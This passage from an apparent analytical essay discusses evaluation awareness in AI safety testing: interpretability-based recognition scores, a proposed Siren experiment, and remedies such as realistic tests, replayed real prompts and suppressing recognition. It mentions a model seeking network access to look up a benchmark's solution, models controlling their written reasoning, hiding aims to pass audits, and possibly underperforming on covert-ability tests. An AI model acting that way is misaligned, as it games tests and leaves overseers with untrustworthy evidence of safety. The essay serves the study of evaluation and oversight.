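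Anthropic also measures test recognition from a model's internal activity. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which read this activity, to review each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

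This measure is more relevant than the 96% because it requires a link to behaviour. But it doesn't show whether the model would have chosen differently without the awareness, or whether the other choice would have been worse. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. The company could estimate part of it by adding a line about testing to a random half of its Siren scenarios. Detecting a difference between misuse rates of 1% and 3% with 80% power takes about 760 independent scenarios in each half. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, though their shared sandboxes would reduce the power. This experiment would measure the effect of making the model more suspicious. Making it less suspicious is harder, since a line insisting that the situation is real could arouse suspicion.

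### Three remedies and their assumptions

More realistic tests are meant to make the model no more suspicious than it is in real use. They remove the bias only if the model has no usable clue that it is being tested. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a benchmark of software tasks called Senior SWE-Bench, thinks no benchmark is entirely free of such clues. Claude Fable 5 noticed that one of the benchmark's tasks seemed to match a change in a public project, and looked for network access to find the project's solution. Safety tests are even harder to disguise, because an unlikely temptation is itself a clue. Siren's tasks were routine, yet the recent models voiced suspicion in about half or more of the scenarios.

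Evaluators can check how realistic their test scenarios are by comparing how often the model suspects it is being tested in those scenarios and in real work. They need a measure that also covers suspicion the model doesn't express. Its written reasoning may not be enough, because a model may be able to control what that reasoning contains. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at doing this.

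Prompts drawn from real use avoid many artificial clues. The main example is the OpenAI study that replayed ChatGPT conversations with a new model. This remedy assumes that the model can't distinguish a replay from a live conversation, and that future users will ask for much the same things as past ones. The first assumption is harder to meet for agents, because evaluators must simulate the files and websites the agent would use. Real prompts also contain few opportunities for serious misconduct, so they provide little information about the rare situations that Siren creates on purpose.

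The third remedy alters the model rather than the test. Researchers look for internal activity that accompanies recognition, suppress it, and rerun the same scenarios. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic's use of this approach on Claude Mythos Preview. The failure rate with recognition suppressed is an estimate of f₀, even if the model normally recognises nearly every trial.

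That estimate is unbiased only if the alteration removes all recognition and changes nothing else that affects the result. If some recognition remains, the estimate stays too close to the original one. If the alteration also weakens the model's general caution or its ability to do the task, the failure rate could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to recognising the test. Suppressing unrelated activity of similar strength provides a partial check, since a similar change in the failure rate would suggest that the disturbance itself was responsible.

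Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, suggests measuring how well models can evade an audit. If a model often knows that it is under audit and can hide its aims, it would probably pass even if it were misaligned, so passing would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic uses a version of this argument for Mythos 5.2. It found that the model had stronger covert abilities than earlier Claude models on several tests, especially when monitors could not see the model's reasoning, but considers the absolute level low enough to support claims that rely on detecting harmful actions. The argument assumes that the model did its best on those tests, but a model that recognised them might have had a reason to underperform.
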